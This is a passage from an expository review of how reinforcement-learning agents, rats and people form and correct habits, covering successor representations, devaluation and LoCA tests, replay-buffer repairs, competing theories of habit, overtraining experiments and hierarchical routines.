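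Now the tester empties the red box and puts the agent directly in front of it. The agent changes R(red) to 0. The next time it stands at the entrance, going left is worth 1 × 0 = 0, so it goes right, even though it hasn't walked the left corridor since the tester emptied the box.

In a separate test, the boxes keep their values but the corridors swap ends, so the left one now leads to the blue box and the right one to the red. The tester starts the agent inside each corridor so that it can learn this. The agent updates its expected visits from the corridors but not from the entrance, because it has not started there since the swap. Back at the entrance, it still expects going left to lead to the red box.

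| Learner | Values of left and right after the red box loses its value | Values of left and right after the corridors swap ends |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 10 and 2 | 10 and 2 |
| Successor representation | 0 and 2 | 10 and 2 |
| Model-based | 0 and 2 | 2 and 10 |

Going right is correct in both cases, but only the model-based learner goes right in both. It plans from single steps, so a change to one step affects every plan that includes that step. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* points out that failures on such tests can reveal which learned quantities an agent is reusing.

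The agent with the successor representation may not recover even with more experience. With a learning rate of 0.1, it values going left at 2 + 8 × 0.9ⁿ after n more trips to the left. This value approaches 2 but always stays above it. The agent still values going right at 2, so it will keep going left until it happens to try the corridor on the right.

The table of expected visits also reflects the agent's old policy. If the agent never enters a side room, its expected number of visits there is close to zero, so even a large new reward there adds almost nothing to the value of going towards the room. Researchers call a test with this kind of change *policy revaluation*.

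### Which kind of learner people resemble

A standard devaluation test can't distinguish a successor representation from a full model, because both adapt to the new reward. To separate them, researchers also need to change the transitions some steps away from the choice. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes such a task. People see two sequences of three stimuli, each ending in a different reward. Later they see only the second half of each sequence, with either the rewards or the final stimuli swapped. Then they choose between the two starting stimuli, which they have not seen since the change.

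*The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments in which people adapted better to changed rewards than to changed transitions. A pure model-free learner would adapt to neither change and a standard model-based learner would adapt to both, so the result suggests that people use something like a successor representation.

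Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, ran a larger test with 520 people who drank alcohol, half of them in a high-risk pattern. Participants moved through ten states in a virtual apartment or a virtual bar and learned which of four paths gave the most reward. They then started partway through and encountered a changed reward or a changed connection between states. Finally, they made five choices from the beginning without feedback, so that, like a rat tested without food, they could not learn from the test itself. Musial and colleagues excluded anybody who had not initially learned the best path. In a control condition, they added a reward that left the best path unchanged, to measure how often people switched through forgetting or exploration. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement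 learning* describes a smaller study, with 24 people, that also compared a changed-reward condition with a matched control.

The 130 low-risk drinkers in the apartment adapted well when rewards changed. When connections changed, they switched no more often than in the control condition. This matched a successor representation, but they also did well on policy revaluation, where the usual version should fail. Musial and colleagues suggest that people may have built their table of expected visits as if they would move at random, so that it also covered places they rarely chose to visit. They may instead have used model-based learning and updated their knowledge of rewards faster than their knowledge of connections. Models with a random-policy table fitted the choices somewhat better, but the data were not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

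Both low-risk and high-risk drinkers also seemed to rely more on model-free learning in the bar. A tester should therefore be careful about applying a result from one setting to another, even for the same kind of agent.

Repeating a test can make it less informative. In the *two-step task*, a common laboratory test, a first choice leads to one of two states with changing reward probabilities. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits* shows that a model-free agent can learn to use where it last found a reward as a cue for its next first choice. It then behaves much like a model-based agent, although it does no planning. An agent has no opportunity to learn such a cue when the test is a single change of a kind it has not met before.

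### When an agent returns to an old reward

Programs also benefit from separate rewards. Sargent, Barry and colleagues (2022), in *Temporally Extended Successor Representations*, trained agents for 10,000 episodes to reach a goal in a grid, then moved the goal and trained them for another 10,000. Some agents chose both an action and how many times to repeat it, up to seven. One of these, *skip Q-learning*, stored a value for each choice, and another, *t-SR*, used a successor representation.

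Both agents learned the original location at about the same rate. After the move, skip Q-learning kept returning to the old location for many episodes, which left it little chance of finding the new one. In the hardest grid, t-SR relearned the shortest path about 3.5 times as fast as the next-fastest agent. The researchers set the learning rate to 1, so each update completely replaced the previous value, and a low rate can't explain why skip Q-learning kept going back. But in Q-learning, the new value of a move also depends on the stored value of what comes next, so an old reward can still affect the values along a path.

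### Deep agents that had a model but failed to use it

Having a model of the environment doesn't guarantee that an agent will pass these tests. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced the *Local Change Adaptation* (LoCA) test for deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. The test environment has two goals at opposite ends. Reaching goal 1 gives a reward of 4 and reaching goal 2 gives 2, so an agent learns to head for goal 1 from almost everywhere. Then the reward for goal 1 drops to 1. During this stage the agent always starts close to goal 1, behind a one-way passage, so it sees the new reward but nothing of the rest of the environment. A good model-based agent should head for goal 2 if it is later started elsewhere.

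In the original design, the agent then trains in the whole environment. At regular intervals, the researchers stop its learning and start it roughly midway between the goals. The *LoCA regret* is

sum over all evaluations of (1 − f) × Δ

where f is the share of runs that reach goal 2 in time and Δ is the number of training steps between evaluations. If evaluations come every 1,000 steps and f is 0, then 0.5, then 1 from there on, the regret is 1,500 steps. An agent that has already worked out the right policy scores 0.

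In a small grid, a planner that stored its model in a table scored 0 (lower is better), even when the researchers cut its learning rate to a tenth or added irrelevant information that made the state space five times larger. Sarsa, a model-free method, scored about 14,900. The researchers then tried MuZero, which had mastered Atari games, go and chess by planning with a learned model. On a task in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill, MuZero's best score was about 2,200, against 7,300 for Sarsa. MuZero therefore transferred something, but it fell well short of ideal model-based behaviour. With the same settings, it needed more training than Sarsa to learn the new task from scratch, so a ranking by ordinary learning speed would have put Sarsa first. PlaNet, another model-based agent, could not solve the car task, so the researchers could not draw a conclusion about it.

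*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) replaced the regret with a pass-or-fail test. An agent passes if it gets close to the best possible return before the change, and does so again after the change when it has since trained only in the area around goal 1. The evaluations start from anywhere in the environment. If the agent never masters the original task, the test is inconclusive. Later training across the whole environment can show whether a failing agent could learn the new task at all.

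PlaNet and DreamerV2 both failed this version, in which a jointed arm had to reach one of two targets. Wan and colleagues identified four causes of failure across the agents they studied:

- **Planning in too few places.** One simple agent learned a model but updated only the value of the state it was in. After the change it saw only the area around goal 1, so its values elsewhere remained out of date. Wan and colleagues think that a similar problem partly explains MuZero's result.
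- **An old policy inside the model.** Another agent predicted where it would be two steps later. That depends on what it does at the second step, and it had learned the prediction while it was heading for goal 1.
- **Old data.** PlaNet and DreamerV2 train their networks on a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience. When the buffer still contained the old rewards, DreamerV2 went on overestimating goal 1.
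- **Forgetting.** When the researchers cleared the buffer at the change, DreamerV2 learned the correct reward for goal 1 but lost its knowledge of the rewards elsewhere. Neural networks often lose old knowledge when they train only on new data, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*.

The raw scores could have misled a tester. After the change, Sarsa scored higher than the two simple model-based agents that failed. It still followed the old policy and collected 1 point at goal 1, while they mostly moved back and forth and got nothing.

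### Later agents that pass

MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2 date from 2019 and 2020, and researchers have since found ways to make PlaNet and DreamerV2 pass the test. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, changed which memories the agent discards. An ordinary replay buffer deletes its oldest entry when it is full. Their buffer deletes the oldest entry from the same neighbourhood as the new one, once that neighbourhood has enough entries. New experience near goal 1 therefore replaces old experience near goal 1, and memories of goal 2 stay.

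With this buffer, both agents passed. DreamerV2's predictions show why. With a large ordinary buffer, it predicted a value of about 2.5 for goal 1 instead of 1. With a small one, it predicted goal 1 correctly but forgot goal 2. It made neither error with the new buffer. In the hill task, a simpler agent needed only about 30,000 stored entries with the new buffer, but failed with even the best ordinary buffer, which held 4.5 million.

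In one grid task, agents with the two largest ordinary buffers temporarily reached nearly optimal performance after the change. By then, enough new data had come in to correct goal 1, and the buffers still held experience of goal 2. As training continued, that experience dropped out of the buffers and performance fell again, so a tester who stopped at the first good score would have missed the decline.

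Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup divided the model itself into parts in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024). Their agent groups states by reward, which in these tests produced one part for each goal and one for everything else. When it encounters an unfamiliar reward, it clears the old data for the affected part and retrains only that part. PlaNet and Dreamer adapted faster with this method than with the local-forgetting buffer, and they also passed when the rewards were noisy.

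These repairs have been tested under easier conditions than a deployed agent might face. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues studied only changed rewards, in tasks that were easy to explore, and the arm needed only about 25 actions to reach a target. Alver and colleagues also made the area around goal 1 slippery, which changes the effects of actions. But after a change, the version they used with PlaNet and Dreamer retrains only its reward predictor, so its success can't show that it learned the new transitions.

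*Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (2026) tests how simulated robots adapt when their transition dynamics change. One agent received no rewards after the change and relied on the rewards its model predicted. It recovered at first, so here too an early measurement would have recorded a successful adaptation. Its performance then became erratic and declined, especially in the orbital and assembly tasks. An agent that still received rewards performed nearly as well as one retrained from scratch. Updates to the model of the robot's movements probably caused the decline by changing the internal representation from which the model had learned to predict reward.

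## Telling apart stored values and repetition as causes of habit

An agent that keeps pressing a lever for a food it now refuses may be following a high stored value left over from when the food was good. Or it may have pressed so often that it now presses whenever it sees the lever, regardless of what pressing once earned. *Theory-based Habit Modeling for Enhancing Behavior Prediction* (2021) traces these two explanations to the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who distinguished a law of effect (actions grow stronger through their results) from a law of exercise (actions grow stronger through use). The cause matters for correcting the habit, because taking away the reward should eventually end a habit caused by a stored value but may do nothing about one caused by repetition.

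### Control by the less uncertain estimate

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, identify habits with stored model-free values. In their theory, a model-free and a model-based controller work side by side, and each keeps track of how uncertain its own estimates are. A choice then takes three steps:

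1. Each controller estimates the value of every available action, as a probability distribution with a mean and a variance.
2. For each action, the agent keeps the mean from whichever controller has the smaller variance.
3. The agent chooses among the actions at random, with higher probabilities for higher kept values.

Uncertainty here means the agent's lack of knowledge, not randomness in outcomes. An agent that knows a lever delivers a reward exactly half the time is not uncertain about that figure. Certainty doesn't itself make an action more attractive, because the agent uses the variance to choose between estimates and then judges the action by the estimate it chose.

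Early in training both controllers have little data, but the model-based one makes better use of it. It can use a single pellet to update its estimates for every step on the way to the food, whereas the model-free controller works back from the food one step at a time, over repeated trials. Later, both have plenty of data, but their uncertainty levels off above zero because each allows for the possibility that the task has changed, which would make old data less relevant. Errors from planning then become important, because planning requires shortcuts, such as ignoring some branches. Daw and colleagues assume that each step of the search adds some noise, whereas looking up a stored value adds none.

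The numbers below are invented to illustrate this reasoning. The rat must press the lever and then go to the food tray, so valuing the lever takes two steps of search and valuing the tray takes one. Each step adds 2 units of variance.

| Action and training | Model-based variance | Model-free variance | Estimate used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever, little training | 10 + 4 = 14 | 30 | Model-based |
| Lever, long training | 2 + 4 = 6 | 5 | Model-free |
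| Food tray, long training | 2 + 2 = 4 | 5 | Model-based |
| Lever, long training, with a second action for a second food | 4 + 4 = 8 | 10 | Model-based |

In the last row, the rat has divided its experience between two actions, so both controllers have less data about each. This hurts the model-free controller more.

After moderate training, rats press a lever less for a devalued food, but after extensive training they don't. If they have learned two actions for two foods, they stay sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. Entries to the food tray also seem to stay sensitive, but the evidence is weaker because the effect in the experiment that Daw and colleagues reproduce was significant only when data from several groups were pooled. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, keeps overtrained rats sensitive to devaluation, while damage to parts of the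 prefrontal cortex makes even moderately trained rats insensitive.

On this theory, an agent acting from habit is reasonably relying on its stored value, which is usually the more accurate estimate after long practice. The agent errs after devaluation because spoiling the food does not change its confidence in that value.

Other theories also have two controllers compete, but use a different rule to decide which one wins. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* predicts that an overtrained animal stays goal-directed if its two rewards are about equally good, and forms a habit if one is clearly better. In the theory of Daw and colleagues, the relative size of the rewards does not affect which controller wins.

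### Repetition without values

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig proposed in *Habits without Values* (2019) that a habit contains no estimate of reward at all. Each action has a habit strength H, which depends only on how often and how recently the agent has chosen it. *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior* writes out the update for a choice between two actions:

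H(chosen) ← H(chosen) + α × (1 − H(chosen))

H(other) ← H(other) + α × (0 − H(other))

If the learning rate α is 0.1 and both strengths start at 0.5, twenty presses in a row raise the lever's strength to 0.94 and lower the chain's to 0.06. The result is the same whether the presses brought pellets, nothing or electric shocks.

A goal-directed controller shares control with the habit. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* (Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that favours whichever of the two distinguishes more sharply between the available actions. For the habit, this depends on how far apart the habit strengths are, and for the goal-directed controller, on how much the actions' outcomes differ. If food arrives only after a press, pressing and waiting have very different outcomes, so the habit needs many repetitions to take over. If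 food arrives almost as often without a press, the outcomes differ little and the habit takes over sooner.

This rule can also explain why rats with two actions and two foods stay goal-directed. They divide their responses between the two actions, so neither habit becomes much stronger than the other.

A habit process that ignores reward can still learn something useful if something else makes the first choices. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account of human reward-based learning*, simulated agents that chose between two options. A habit process on its own performed at chance. When it shared control with a simple memory of the last result from each option, the memory led the agent to the better option more often, and the habit process copied those choices. The habit process learned a policy much like a reward learner's, though it used a simpler rule.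 Repetition may also help by keeping policies compact, though this reduces reward somewhat, according to a proposal by Samuel Gershman cited in *Habits of Mind* (2023).

### An experiment in which the predictions part

In ordinary training, an agent repeats an action because the action brings reward, so the action's stored value and the number of repetitions rise together. To separate their effects, the tester has to make the agent repeat an action for a reason other than reward.

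Suppose a blue button always gives 4 points and a green one always gives 6. For 100 trials, a light shows the agent which button to press. The light's colour is random but four times as likely to be blue as green, and the agent knows this. Then the light goes off and the agent chooses freely.

With a learning rate of 0.1 and values that start at zero, about 80 blue presses and 20 green ones give stored values of 4.0 and 5.3, so a model-free learner will favour green. The habit strengths will be around 0.8 for blue and 0.2 for green, so under the repetition account, habit should pull the agent towards blue. The goal-directed controller also favours green, so whether the agent chooses blue depends on how much weight that controller has. For comparison, a second copy of the agent is trained with a light that mostly shows green. If repetition matters, the first copy will choose blue more often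 than the second.

*Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that people may repeat choices because they learn more from good outcomes than from bad ones. This *positivity bias* leaves stored values too high after a run of losses, so the resulting choices can look like pure repetition. The bias gives no reason to prefer blue in the button task, because neither button ever pays less than expected and green pays more than blue.

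Mistakes can also help tell the two accounts apart. Suppose someone has to find the right key among three, and has wrongly pressed key 1 three times and key 3 once. If they learn stored values, they should be warier of key 1. With a starting value of one third and a learning rate of 0.1, key 1 is now worth 0.24 and key 3 is worth 0.30. If repetition strengthens whatever they do, the same starting figure and learning rate give key 1 a strength of 0.51 and key 3 a strength of 0.40, which draws them back to the mistake they have made most often.

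### Five attempts to overtrain people

Overtraining experiments in rats can't distinguish between these accounts, because the rats were rewarded for pressing. In people, the effect has been hard to produce. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) knew of one successful experiment, in which people who trained for three days were less sensitive to devaluation than people who trained for one. Their own five attempts all failed.

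In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid shocks to their wrists. Some had 6 training trials and others had 99. The experimenters then disconnected one of the electrodes and told the students so. Students who had 99 trials were no more likely than those who had 6 to keep pressing the pedal they no longer needed.

Two other attempts closely followed the successful experiment, using key presses that earned snacks. The second had 51 participants. The three-day group averaged about 11,400 presses, compared with 2,100 for the one-day group. After eating their fill of one snack, both groups reduced their pressing for it equally. De Wit and colleagues then added a faster test and explicitly told people to respond only for the preferred snack. Given 27 opportunities for each snack, people responded about 22 times for the preferred one and fewer than three times for the other.

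These results don't show that people are free of habits. In all five experiments, some participants kept responding for devalued outcomes. The training may have been too short, since one diary study found that new habits took 66 days on average to form. De Wit and colleagues also reminded their three-day group every day that they could stop pressing, whereas the original experimenters gave this instruction only on the first day.

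The failures make it harder to interpret other results. People who fail a devaluation test may have a strong habit or weak goal-directed control, and giving them more practice was supposed to distinguish the two. De Wit and colleagues suspect that the poor scores of people with obsessive-compulsive disorder reflect weak goal-directed control. Responses that look habitual may also be goal-directed. *Kicking the habit* (2018) re-examined a test on which people had seemed to act from habit, and found that they knew about the outcomes and that this knowledge could have guided their responses.

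Several studies that de Wit and colleagues cite count more directly against stored values. People who relied more on model-based learning in the two-step task did better on devaluation tests, but estimates of participants' model-free learning were unrelated to their scores. If habits were stored values, strong model-free learners should have done worse. The two-step task is an imperfect measure, though, because a practised model-free learner can make choices that look like planning.

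### Habits that appear only when time is short

Perhaps people in these experiments did have habits but suppressed them before responding. *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation* (Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea with 22 people who learned which of four keys went with each of four unfamiliar symbols. They practised for 4,000 trials over four days. The experimenters then swapped the keys for two of the symbols.

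Without time pressure, the practice seemed to have no lasting effect. People needed about 44 trials to master the new arrangement, compared with 40 when they had barely practised the old one. The experimenters then had them respond exactly on the last of four tones, and varied how long before that tone the symbol appeared. With less than 300 milliseconds to prepare, people guessed. With 300 to 600 milliseconds, they often pressed the old key, and with more time they mostly pressed the right one. In the first 300 milliseconds during which an accurate answer was possible, the old response was 25 percentage points more common than after minimal practice.

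Hardwick and colleagues explain this with two preparation times. When a person sees a symbol, they automatically prepare the old response, which is ready at time T_A. The goal-directed response is ready later, at T_B, and replaces it. The person gives the old response only if they have to act between T_A and T_B, so a habit can exist for years without anyone noticing it.

A second group of 14 people practised for 20 days and 20,000 trials. They pressed the old key even more often under time pressure, and this time the habit also slowed them when they learned the new arrangement at their own pace. Practice had made the old response faster to prepare, which widened the gap between T_A and T_B. A model with only that change predicted the increase in old-key presses well, so the habit need not have become stronger.

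Hardwick and colleagues point out that most of the tests in de Wit and colleagues' unsuccessful experiments required people to hold back a response, not to replace it with another. Someone may prepare the old response and still manage not to make it.

Zhang and colleagues get a similar effect without any rule that assigns control. In their model, the agent's preference for each action builds up until one reaches a threshold. Habit strength sets where the preference starts, and goals set how fast it grows. Ignoring random variation, suppose the preference for the lever starts at 6 and gains 1 per step, while the preference for the chain, the better option, starts at 0 and gains 2. With a threshold of 10, the agent chooses the lever after four steps. With a threshold of 20, it chooses the chain after ten. Two agents with the same habit can therefore behave differently if one is more hurried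 and so has a lower threshold.

Reward may also affect whether people prepare the habitual or the goal-directed response first. *Reward accelerates the preparation of goal-directed actions* (2021) used forced responses to show that people prepare goal-directed actions faster when they have more to gain. Paying people to avoid an old response could therefore reduce slips without weakening the habit.

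The forced-response experiments are the best evidence here that practice creates habits in people, but they can't show what a habit consists of. The practised key was also the correct key throughout training, so its stored value and its habit strength rose together.

### What people learn from repeated mistakes

Collins examined mistakes in seven datasets from 594 people. In most of the datasets, participants learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each picture. They learned two to six pictures at once, which varied the load on *working memory*, the small amount of information a person can keep actively in mind.

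People avoided keys that had already proved wrong when there were few pictures, but this tendency largely disappeared with six. In two of the datasets it reversed late in learning, and people who made an error usually pressed whichever of the two wrong keys they had wrongly pressed more often before. None of the models that combined working memory with stored values could reproduce this pattern, including one whose stored values ignored losses.

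The best model combined a fast, forgetful working memory with a slow process that strengthened the link between a picture and a key after every press. Errors also strengthened the link, though possibly by less than successes did. The same combination also fit best in an experiment where feedback was sometimes misleading, and adding stored values as a third process did not improve the fit.

This is the strongest evidence for the repetition account in people, but it has limits. Collins acknowledges that stored values might contribute more in other tasks. When people later make choices without feedback and can no longer rely on working memory, their choices fit standard reward learning. Because the proposed habit process needs working memory to steer it, it is also unclear how much the results apply to rats or to tasks that last for weeks.

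Another recent analysis casts doubt on slowly averaged values but doesn't support the repetition account. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* describes programs that an AI system wrote to predict people's choices among four options. In the simplified version of one program, the latest reward from an option replaces that option's old value. This memory for outcomes can explain why people persist after a good result, but not why they would repeat a mistake.

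### Which repair works on an artificial agent

An agent's developers can sometimes tell from its learning rule whether stored values or repetition caused a habit. A plain Q-learner has only stored values. A model trained to reproduce its own past actions, including the failures, comes close to following the repetition rule, because training makes every recorded action more likely regardless of its outcome. Many agents go through both kinds of training, and their developers need a test to identify the cause.

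To look for stored values, an investigator can log the value of each available action, how many updates produced it and when it was last updated. If the agent also plans, they can also log the planner's estimate at every choice, even when the agent doesn't use it. If the planner's estimate is right but the agent acts on an old value, that suggests a fault in the rule that decides whether the planner or the stored values control the action. If the planner's estimate is also wrong, weak planning may be the problem, as it may be in some of the patients who fail devaluation tests.

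An investigator can look for repetition by logging how often the agent has taken each action in each situation. The count has to include actions that failed and actions the agent took because it was instructed to or had no alternative. Logging only successes would make it impossible to separate the effects of repetition from those of stored values.

Lowering the reward is enough to correct a habit caused by stored values, but not one caused by repetition. Suppose the lever has a stored value of 10 and the chain has a stored value of 2, and after twenty lever presses their habit strengths are 0.94 and 0.06. The tester saves this state and tries two treatments, each on a fresh copy with a learning rate of 0.1.

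| Treatment | Stored values of lever and chain | Habit strengths of lever and chain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 and 2 | 0.94 and 0.06 |
| 16 lever presses that bring nothing | 1.9 and 2 | 0.99 and 0.01 |
| 7 chain pulls while the lever is out of reach | 10 and 2 | 0.45 and 0.55 |

Unrewarded lever presses correct the stored value of pressing if learning is still switched on, but they strengthen a habit of repetition. Practice with the chain weakens a habit of repetition but doesn't correct the lever's stored value. An agent that goes straight back to the lever after using the chain is therefore probably following a stored value, while one that keeps pressing long after the food has stopped probably has a habit of repetition. Lowering the reward can still weaken that habit indirectly, if a goal-directed controller then chooses the chain often enough to build a new one.

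Language-model agents need a further control. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, point out that such a model has been trained on many descriptions of how people behave, and this text may lead it to act like a person with a habit. To test changes that training made to the weights, they propose a *told copy*, which is the same model before that training, with the training history described in its context. If the told copy persists in the same way, the experiment can't distinguish the effect of practice from the effect of reading about it. The tester must first check on another task that the copy can use such a description.

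The forced-response results are a reason to repeat the test with less time to choose, whichever treatment seems to work. For a program that plans, the nearest equivalent is a limit on the number of planning steps. If an agent chooses the chain when allowed 50 planning steps but the lever when allowed only two, it still has its old habit.

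## Checking for routines and subgoals that run without feedback

Much practised behaviour comes in units longer than a single action such as pressing a lever. Someone who drives to the office every morning decides to go and then makes a dozen turns without thinking about each one. When their plans change, they may be wrong about one turn, the whole route or going to the office at all. Each fault needs a different repair, so an investigator has to find the level at which the agent went wrong.

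### Options

In *hierarchical reinforcement learning*, an agent can choose whole routines as well as single actions. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) gave the field its standard definition of such a routine, which they call an *option*. It has three parts:

- an initiation set I, the situations in which the agent may start the option;
- an internal policy π(s, a), the probability of taking action a in situation s while the option is running;
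- a stopping condition β(s), the probability that the option ends when the agent arrives in situation s.

One of their examples is an option for opening a door. A robot may start this option wherever there is a door. The internal policy makes the robot reach for, grasp and turn the knob, and the option stops when the robot detects that the door is open. A higher-level policy chooses among the options, but it can choose again only when the current option has stopped. Recent work such as *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) still uses this rule.

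The door-opening policy responds to the robot's situation at every step. If the knob is stuck, the stopping condition is never met and the robot keeps turning the knob. A fixed sequence of actions also counts as an option, but it ignores the situation. A robot running one would turn the stuck knob once and then drive into the door.

A hierarchy of routines and subgoals can make an agent persist in an outdated or mistaken policy in three ways. The agent may run a routine to its end without using the results of each step. It may credit or blame the whole routine for the outcome, and so never find out which step failed. Or it may choose a subgoal out of habit and then plan competently how to reach it.

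### A routine whose third step has stopped working

Suppose a robot carries parts to a workshop in five steps. It picks up a part, drives to the workshop door, presses a button to open the door, drives through and puts the part on a bench. Then the button breaks. The robot can still get in through a corridor that starts at the door, but that route takes longer. The robot has learned that a delivery through the door is worth 10 and a delivery through the corridor is worth 6, and its learning rate is 0.2.

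If the robot re-evaluates only at the end of a routine, it stores one value for each complete routine. It presses the button, drives against the closed door and puts the part down in front of it. The run earns no reward, so the routine's value falls from 10 to 8. Two more runs lower it to 6.4 and then 5.1, and on the fourth run the robot takes the corridor.

Now suppose the robot re-evaluates after each step and counts a press as worth 0 if the door stays shut. It presses the button three times, and the value of pressing falls to 8, then 6.4, then 5.1. Then it takes the corridor, still holding the first part.

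The robot's way of scoring a failed press makes a large difference. Ordinary Q-learning wouldn't count it as 0, because the robot is still at the door and can press again, which has a high stored value. If the robot discounts future reward by 10% per step, the update after a failed press is

Q ← Q + 0.2 × (0.9 × Q − Q) = 0.98 × Q

Each failure lowers the value by only 2%, and the robot presses the button 26 times before the corridor looks better.

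| When the robot re-evaluates | Wasted actions | Learning updates before it takes the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| At the end of the routine | 15 | 3, all to the value of the whole routine |
| After each step, with a failed press worth 0 | 3 | 5, of which 3 are to the value of pressing |
| After each step, with ordinary Q-learning | 26 | 28, of which 26 are to the value of pressing |

Frequent re-evaluation therefore helps only if the agent can recognise a failed step as a failure.

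The robots also learn different things from the broken button. The one that re-evaluates at the end learns that its routine no longer works, but not why. If it has another routine for taking tools through the same door, that routine keeps its old value until it has failed several times too. A robot that has learned that the button doesn't open the door could use that in both jobs.

Sutton and colleagues describe a general form of this contrast. A method that treats options as indivisible gets one training example each time an option finishes, while a method that looks inside them gets an example from every step and can also use that step to update other options that would have taken the same action. In a simulated building with four rooms, the second method was significantly faster at learning what the options led to. However, it requires options that depend only on the current situation.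 A fixed sequence also depends on how far through it the agent is, so the agent may have to finish the sequence before evaluating it.

### Habits as chunks of actions

Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, propose that habits in animals are practised sequences of actions, or *chunks*, which a goal-directed controller selects. The controller judges each chunk by its overall outcome. Once the animal starts a chunk, each action triggers the next, and the animal doesn't evaluate the results along the way. In this account, habits and the goal-directed controller work together, whereas in the theory of Daw and colleagues two controllers compete over each action.

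An overtrained rat might approach the lever, press it and go to the food tray as a single chunk. If the rat associates an outcome with the press alone, devaluing that outcome shouldn't change its behavior, because the controller doesn't evaluate single actions inside a chunk. But devaluing the outcome of the whole chunk should make the rat stop.

Balleine and Dezfouli cite an experiment in which rats learned two sequences that earned different outcomes. The individual responses were insensitive to devaluation and contingency degradation, but the rats performed a sequence less when its outcome had lost its value. This counts against the view that habits are pure repetition. In another experiment, devaluation had less effect on presses that rats followed immediately with a visit to the food tray than on other presses, as expected if the former belonged to a chunk.

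The account makes no firm prediction about devaluation unless the tester knows where a chunk begins and ends. A tester who decides this after seeing the result could explain either outcome. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, found a way to identify chunks without devaluation. Fifteen people did 270 trials of a version of the two-step task. On each trial, they pressed one of two keys to bring up one of two slot machines, and each key brought up its usual machine 70% of the time. They then pressed one of the same two keys to play the machine, and won money or nothing.

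Suppose someone presses left, one of two machines comes up, and they press right and win. On the next trial they press left again, but the other machine comes up. The earlier win provided no information about which key is better on this machine, so a person who decides at each step has no reason to press right. A person running the chunk "left, right" will press right anyway. After a win, people who repeated the first key tended to repeat the second, even on a different machine. A general liking for the second key can't explain this, because the win didn't make them more likely to repeat it when they changed their first key.

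Response times fit the same explanation. People pressed the second key in less than 379 milliseconds when they were completing a sequence, and took more than 437 milliseconds when they weren't. Rats that had learned a similar task also repeated whole sequences.

Dezfouli and Balleine concluded that chunks could explain the habits in this task without stored values for single actions. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, objected that this conclusion depends on the task's rewards. Every win ends with the same picture of money, so a person could learn that "left, right" leads to money without considering which machine produced it. Morris and Cushman instead used scores from −5 to 5, which should lead people to track which key on which machine earned each score. Even a planner that uses chunks should then start with the key that usually brings back the machine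 that gave a high score.

In two experiments, people still tended to repeat whichever first key had preceded a good score, even if that key rarely led to the machine that gave the score. A model-free learner would do the same. The experiments also produced clear evidence of chunks. People therefore seem to use both mechanisms, so finding a chunk doesn't rule out an outdated stored value elsewhere.

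People can also correct a practised response partway through a task. In Oh and Collins's *Computational insights from a novel habit induction protocol* (2025), students moved a figure through a maze in three steps, each with its own key. The figure's starting colour showed which of two sets of rules applied, but the figure then turned black, so students had to remember the colour. In two of the maze's four arms, the correct final key depended on the rules. One group practised the first set for 200 trials and another for 600, and both then learned the second set. The test mixed trials from the two sets at random. At the last step, students had three seconds to press keys freely, without feedback.

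Oh and Collins measured how much more often people slipped towards the practised rules than away from them. Between half a second and one second into the last step, this bias was 17 percentage points larger in the 600-trial group. In the final half second, the difference was less than two points and no longer significant. The overtrained students had started with the practised response and then corrected it without being told it was wrong.

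The 17-point difference is weaker evidence than it appears. Oh and Collins excluded about half of the participants, for reasons such as missing trials or not learning the second set, leaving 73. Much of the difference also came from the 600-trial group making fewer slips when the practised rules were correct. Its extra slips under the new rules were not statistically significant on their own.

### Old goals pursued with good plans

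A chunk is fairly easy to recognise because it goes wrong when it meets an obstacle. An outdated goal is harder to spot because the agent can still plan around obstacles while pursuing it. Cushman and Morris (2015), in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*, proposed that people often choose a goal by its stored value and then plan how to reach it. This saves effort because there are far too many possible goals to evaluate each by planning.

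Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018), in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, give the example of a journalist who tries to get interviews every day because interviews have been worthwhile before. The journalist still has to plan each one, since interviewing a president takes a different plan from interviewing a dissident. If the newspaper stopped printing interviews, the journalist might go on arranging them skilfully, and no single phone call would look like a mistake.

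Kool and colleagues also describe one of Cushman and Morris's experiments. On each trial, people chose between two actions from a set of four. Actions 1 and 3 usually led to a blue state, and the other two to a red one. All four had the same small chance of leading to a green state instead.

Suppose someone chooses action 1, presumably to reach blue, but lands in green and gets a reward there. A planner would learn nothing useful for the next choice, because every action is equally likely to lead to green. A model-free learner that stores values for single actions would raise only the value of action 1. But in several experiments the reward also made people more likely to choose action 3. Both actions can lead to blue, so the reward had apparently raised the stored value of the goal of reaching blue.

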